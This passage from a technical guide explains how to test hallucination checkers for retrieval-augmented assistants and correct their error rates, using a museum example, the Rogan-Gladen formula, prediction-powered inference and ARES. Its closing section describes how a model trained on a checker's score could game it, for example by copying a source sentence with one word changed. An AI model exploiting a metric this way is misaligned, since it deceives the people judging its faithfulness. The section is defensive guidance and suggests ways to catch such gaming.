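| Up to 10,000 | Simple or hard | With or without | A large model with worked examples in the prompt (about $90 before the cost of the examples and any explanations) |
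| About 100,000 | Simple | Not needed | A small checker or decision model (about $5, compared with $890 for the large model) |
| About 100,000 | Simple | For flagged claims | A small checker, with a large model to explain its flags |
| About 100,000 | Hard | With or without | A mid-priced language model with worked examples |
| A million or more | Simple | Not needed | A small checker on one's own GPU, or a decision model (about $48 per million) |
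| A million or more | Hard | For flagged claims | A small checker trained on multi-hop claims, with a large model to review its flags and a random sample of the claims it accepts |
| The same test set after every change | Simple or hard | With or without | A large model that sees annotated errors from earlier answers, as in FaithJudge |

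## Testing a metric on one's own data and correcting its error rate

A developer can't determine from published accuracy figures how often a metric will be wrong on new documents and questions. In Godbole and Jia's test, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B underestimated the share of unsupported claims by 9 to 11 percentage points for all three systems in REVEAL. In ExpertQA, it flagged 74.8% of the claims from one system based on GPT-4, while people rejected 22.1%.

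The errors were often larger for whole responses than for individual claims. On the MS MARCO questions, the checker rejected 26.2% of Llama-2-70B's claims, while people rejected 3.6%. The checker found an unsupported claim in 34.7% of the answers, compared with 6.1% when people checked them.

The two leading checkers also misjudged the significance of 20% to 26% of the differences between systems. The paper's appendix lists one case in which the smaller MiniCheck reversed the order of two systems.

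A developer can measure such errors with a few hundred labelled claims and partly correct for them. Suppose a museum runs a question-answering assistant and uses a metric to check 5,000 claims from last month's answers. The metric flags 900 of them, or 18%. Its detection rate on these answers is 70% and its false-alarm rate is 8%, but the museum doesn't know either rate yet.

### Sampling the answers

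The sample should cover each type of answer the assistant gives, such as opening hours, prices taken from a table and longer replies about the collection. It should also include answers from at least two systems, to avoid the problem with question difficulty in Brabant's test. Godbole and Jia recommend sampling across levels of word overlap with the source and testing claims whose support is scattered through a long document.

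Errors may be scarce in a random sample. If 5% of claims are unsupported, people have to label about 1,000 claims to find 50 bad ones. Labelling extra flagged claims finds them faster, but the raw counts are then misleading. Suppose the museum's staff label 100 flagged claims and 100 others:

| | All claims | Labelled | Unsupported among those labelled | Estimate for all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
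| Flagged | 900 | 100 | 63 | 567 |
| Not flagged | 4,100 | 100 | 6 | 246 |

The raw counts give a detection rate of 63 out of 69, or 91%. Scaling each row up to its full size lowers the detection rate to 567 out of 813, or 70%, and the false-alarm rate from 28% to 8%. The museum needs the same weighting if it deliberately labels more answers of a rare type.

### Labelling the claims blind

Two people should label every claim independently, without seeing the metric's verdict or which system wrote the answer. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which tests whether recommended items exist in a shop's catalogue, acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict. Seeing the verdict pulls people towards agreeing with it, so a metric tested this way will look better than it is.

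The labellers should read exactly the text the metric received, or differences in evidence will look like errors. They also need written rules for arithmetic, background knowledge, advice and refusals. After labelling, they can discuss their disagreements and mark claims that remain ambiguous. Their original labels are worth keeping as a record of how often people agree.

### Estimating the two error rates

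Suppose the staff instead label 100 randomly chosen claims and find 16 unsupported. The metric flagged 11 of those 16 and 7 of the 84 supported claims, which gives a detection rate of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 8%. These are close to the true rates, but the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 44% to 86% for detection and 4% to 16% for false alarms. Splitting the sample by answer type would leave only a few unsupported claims in each group.

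Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because claims in the same answer share passages and often share mistakes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles a similar problem with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the original data and recalculates the result. The study does this 10,000 times, drawing whole papers instead of single items. The museum should likewise draw whole answers, with all their claims.

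### Setting the threshold

A checker that returns a score lets the developer choose the threshold. The best threshold depends on how the score will be used, and one that separates supported from unsupported claims well can still give a poor estimate of how often a system is wrong.

Godbole and Jia tested this with Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on the four parts of RAGTruth. They used the labelled claims from one answering model to adjust the checker, then estimated the error rates of the other five models. The table gives the average error of those estimates in percentage points, after each of the six models had taken its turn as the calibration model:

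| Part of RAGTruth | No adjustment | Correction formula | Threshold tuned for zero bias | Threshold tuned for balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| MS MARCO questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Yelp records | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

Tuning for zero bias means choosing the threshold at which the checker flags the same share of calibration claims as people do. It reduced the error on all four parts. Tuning for balanced accuracy increased the error on all four, because balanced accuracy gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight, however rare either is. Suppose a new threshold raises the museum metric's detection rate from 70% to 85% and its false-alarm rate from 8% to 20%. Balanced accuracy rises from 81% to 82.5%. But if 5% of claims are unsupported, the share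 flagged also rises, from 11% to 23%.

A threshold chosen for zero bias makes misses and false alarms cancel exactly only at the calibration system's error rate. Suppose the museum picks a threshold that catches 66% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 6.5% of supported ones. It flags 16% of the calibration system's claims, which matches that system's true error rate. On a better system with 5% of its claims unsupported, the same threshold would flag 9.5%.

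The developer should choose the threshold on one part of the labelled data and measure the error rates on another. Otherwise the error rates will look lower than they are. A judge that gives only a yes or no, as in RAGAS, has no threshold to adjust for individual claims, so any correction has to be made after the judge has given its answers.

### Correcting the share of flagged claims

The share of claims that a metric flags, $f$, consists of correct flags and false alarms. If $u$ is the share of claims that are truly unsupported, $d$ the detection rate and $a$ the false-alarm rate, then

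$$f = d\,u + a\,(1-u), \qquad\text{so}\qquad u = \frac{f-a}{d-a}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. For the museum, the correction gives (0.18 − 0.08) / (0.70 − 0.08), or 16%.

The correction is only 2 points here because misses and false alarms nearly cancel. If a better system had 5% of its claims flagged, the formula would give a negative number, because false alarms alone should have produced about 8%. That would suggest the false-alarm rate used in the formula is too high for this system, or the sample is too small.

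The result also inherits the uncertainty in both error rates. Its standard error is roughly

$$\frac{1}{d-a}\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n}+u^2\,\frac{d(1-d)}{m_u}+(1-u)^2\,\frac{a(1-a)}{m_s}}$$

where $n$ is the number of claims the metric has judged, and $m_u$ and $m_s$ are the numbers of unsupported and supported claims that people have labelled. Lee and colleagues add small adjustments for short samples. With the museum's 100 random labels, their 95% interval runs from about 5% to 27%. Judging another million claims with the metric would hardly narrow it, since almost all the uncertainty comes from the 100 labels.

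Dividing by $d-a$ multiplies the errors by 1.6 for the museum and by 5 for a judge with a 40% detection rate and a 20% false-alarm rate. In the catalogue test, the film data had only three labelled examples in one class, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

Calibrating on the best system is a mistake because it makes too few errors to give a good estimate of the metric's detection rate. On the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, people rejected only 0.8% of GPT-3.5's claims. When Godbole and Jia used those claims for the correction formula, the average error for the other models was 65.6 points, compared with 4.5 without correction. Calibrating on Llama-2-13B, which had 9.6% of its claims unsupported, reduced the error to 1.8 points.

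For example, suppose the museum's best system has only four unsupported claims in the labelled sample, and the metric catches one. The estimated detection rate is then 25%. If the metric flags 18% of the system's claims, the formula estimates that (0.18 − 0.08) / (0.25 − 0.08), or 59%, are unsupported. Even with a true detection rate of 70%, the metric would catch one or none of the four about one time in 12.

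### Combining human labels with the metric's verdicts

The museum could also ignore the metric and use only its staff's labels. Staff rejected 16 of 100 random claims, which gives an estimate of 16% unsupported, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 24%. This interval is narrower than the one from the correction formula, which uses the same labels. Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which the formula does better than human labels alone. If the judge is equally accurate on supported and unsupported claims, it must be at least 85% accurate even in the most favourable case, where half the claims are unsupported.

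Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the labels more efficiently. It starts with the metric's verdicts on a large sample, then uses the labelled claims to measure how far those verdicts are off on average. Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general form of the estimate:

$$\hat{u} = h + \lambda\,(f_{\text{unlabelled}} - f_{\text{labelled}})$$

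Here $h$ is the share of the labelled claims that people reject, and the two $f$ terms are the shares that the metric flags among the unlabelled and labelled claims. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is the share flagged among the unlabelled claims plus a correction, which is $h$ minus the share flagged among the labelled claims. For the museum, the metric flagged 18% of the unlabelled claims. It also flagged 18 of the 100 labelled claims, of which people rejected 16, so the estimate is 18% + (16% − 18%), or 16%.

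The software normally sets $\lambda$ to make the interval as narrow as possible. If the metric's verdicts are unrelated to the human labels, $\lambda$ is set to about zero and the estimate uses only the labels, so the result is still valid even though the effort of running a bad metric is wasted.

The next table compares the three methods at the museum's error rates. It gives the approximate distance from the estimate to each end of the 95% interval, in percentage points:

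| Random claims labelled | Correction formula | Human labels alone | PPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.9 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| 400 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

PPI with 100 human labels does about as well as 150 human labels alone. Martinon and colleagues recommend at least 50 labels for the standard intervals and a bootstrap method for fewer. If the developer analyses each answer type separately, the minimum applies to each type.

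The correction formula is more useful than PPI when the labels are old. Suppose the museum improves its assistant so that only 5% of claims are unsupported, and the metric's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. The metric then flags 11.1% of claims, and the formula gives (0.111 − 0.08) / 0.62, or 5%. PPI with last month's labels and $\lambda = 1$ still subtracts 2 points and gives 9.1%, because it needs labels from the set of answers whose unsupported rate it is estimating. The formula can use old labels as long as the two rates are stable. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the two approaches in more detail.

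### How ARES uses these labels

ARES (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023), an evaluation tool for RAG systems, was an early application of PPI. It first has a language model write questions and answers from the developer's own documents, including deliberately wrong answers. It then uses these to train three small judges, one each for faithfulness, answer relevance and the relevance of the retrieved text. Each judge scores a large sample of a system's answers, and PPI corrects the average score using about 150 to 300 human-labelled examples.

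The researchers tested faithfulness on two collections of human-labelled answers, with 200 labels for each:

| | Dialogue about Wikipedia topics | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are faithful, by human labels | 45.8% | 85.9% |
| ARES estimate | 47.8% | 83.5% |
| Accuracy of the judge on single answers | 62.5% | 84.0% |

Both estimates are within 2.5 points of the human figure, but this is weaker evidence for the judge than it looks, because a random sample of 200 human labels would by itself have a standard error of about 3.5 points on the dialogues and 2.5 on the summaries. A judge that is right 62.5% of the time on a nearly even mix of answers can reduce the number of human labels needed by only about 6%.

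Saad-Falcon and colleagues also ranked nine simulated systems whose success rates were 2.5 points apart. This test covered only the two relevance scores, because the datasets had no human-labelled hallucinations. With 50 labels, the Kendall correlation with the true order ranged from 0.44 to 0.94 across three datasets. With 150 it ranged from 0.72 to 1.0, and with 400 from 0.89 to 1.0. The researchers consider 150 labels the minimum. The judges transferred well between some types of English questions and documents, but badly to other languages, where the correlation was 0.33.

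### Repeating the test after a change

After changing the judge or the verdict prompt, the developer needs to calculate new error rates, but can do so with the claims that people have already labelled. Changing the splitter produces different claims, which need new labels.

A change to the answering model or the retriever also requires fresh labels, because the metric may make different mistakes on the new answers. On MS MARCO, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B flagged 4.3% of GPT-4's claims, so its false-alarm rate on them was at most about 4%. It flagged 26.2% of Llama-2-70B's claims, while people rejected only 3.6% of that model's claims. Its false-alarm rate there was therefore at least 23%, so the same correction could not suit both models.

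### Comparing two systems

Suppose 5% of claims are unsupported in each of two versions of the museum's assistant, but the metric's false-alarm rate is 4% for version A and 12% for version B, perhaps because B paraphrases more. The metric flags 7% of A's claims and 15% of B's. Correcting both with a shared false-alarm rate of 8% widens the gap, with the estimated share of unsupported claims falling below zero for A and reaching 11% for B.

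Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in a test where the judge decided whether answers to biology questions were correct. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but with Mistral Large as the judge, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. PPI with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at 14.9 points.

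A comparison therefore needs labels for both systems' answers to the same questions, and an interval for the difference between the systems. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each system and weakening the conclusion if the rates differ. Similar rates don't guarantee a correct comparison, especially when the two systems are nearly tied.

PPI can directly estimate the difference between two systems. For each question, the developer subtracts one system's metric score from the other's, then does the same with the human scores. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, show that, with a large unlabelled sample, the share of human labels saved is roughly the square of the correlation between these two sets of differences. A correlation of 0.6 saves about 36% of the labels, and one of 0.3 saves about 9%. They tested this on translation,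 but the derivation doesn't depend on the task. To plan the number of labels, developers can use the R package described in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026).

### Warning about single answers

An average score can be accurate even when many individual verdicts are wrong, because the average can be corrected for the metric's error rate. This correction doesn't make an alarm on a single answer more reliable.

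If 5% of the museum's claims are unsupported, then out of 1,000 claims the metric correctly flags 35 of the 50 unsupported ones and wrongly flags 76 of the 950 supported ones. Only 35 of its 111 flags, or 32%, are correct, compared with about 63% when 16% of claims were unsupported. Flags therefore become less reliable as the assistant improves and makes fewer unsupported claims.

Long answers make this worse. If false alarms are independent, an answer with ten supported claims has a $1 - 0.92^{10}$, or 57%, chance of at least one flag. An answer with nine supported claims and one unsupported claim has an 86% chance, so a flag on the whole answer doesn't distinguish the two well. False alarms probably cluster in certain answers, which would lower the 57% somewhat.

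A stricter threshold raises fewer false alarms but misses more errors. If it caught 50% of errors and wrongly flagged 1% of faithful claims, 72% of flags would be right, and only 10% of faithful ten-claim answers would get a flag. That may suit a warning shown to visitors. The original threshold may be better if a member of staff checks every flag before anyone else sees it, since a false alarm then takes only a minute or two to dismiss. Either way, the developer needs to know what share of flags are right at the error rate expected in use, and how many errors get through.

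### Training a model on the score

Using the score as a training reward is the most demanding of the three uses, because training changes the answers being scored. A model rewarded for unflagged claims can become more faithful, or it can learn to make the kinds of unsupported claims that the metric misses.

Suppose the museum trains its assistant to score well on the metric. The share of unsupported claims stays at 16%, but they become harder to detect, so the metric detects 20% of them instead of 70% and flags 10% of all claims instead of 18%. If the museum applies the correction formula with the old error rates, it estimates that only 3% of claims are unsupported, and training appears to have removed most of the errors.

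A model trained to raise a checker's score might learn to exploit the checker's known weaknesses. Godbole and Jia found that checkers missed about half of the unsupported claims that copied heavily from the source, so a model could score well by copying a sentence and changing one word. It might also learn to add the empty phrase that raised scores in Ramprasad and Wallace's test. Both studies tested finished text, not training runs, so they don't show how quickly a model would find these strategies.

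A developer who trains a model on the score should also reward completeness, to discourage very short answers, and evaluate the model with a different metric that is not used in training. People also need to label fresh samples from the model as training proceeds, including claims that the metric accepted. If the detection rate on those samples is falling, a rising reward is no evidence that the model has become more faithful.
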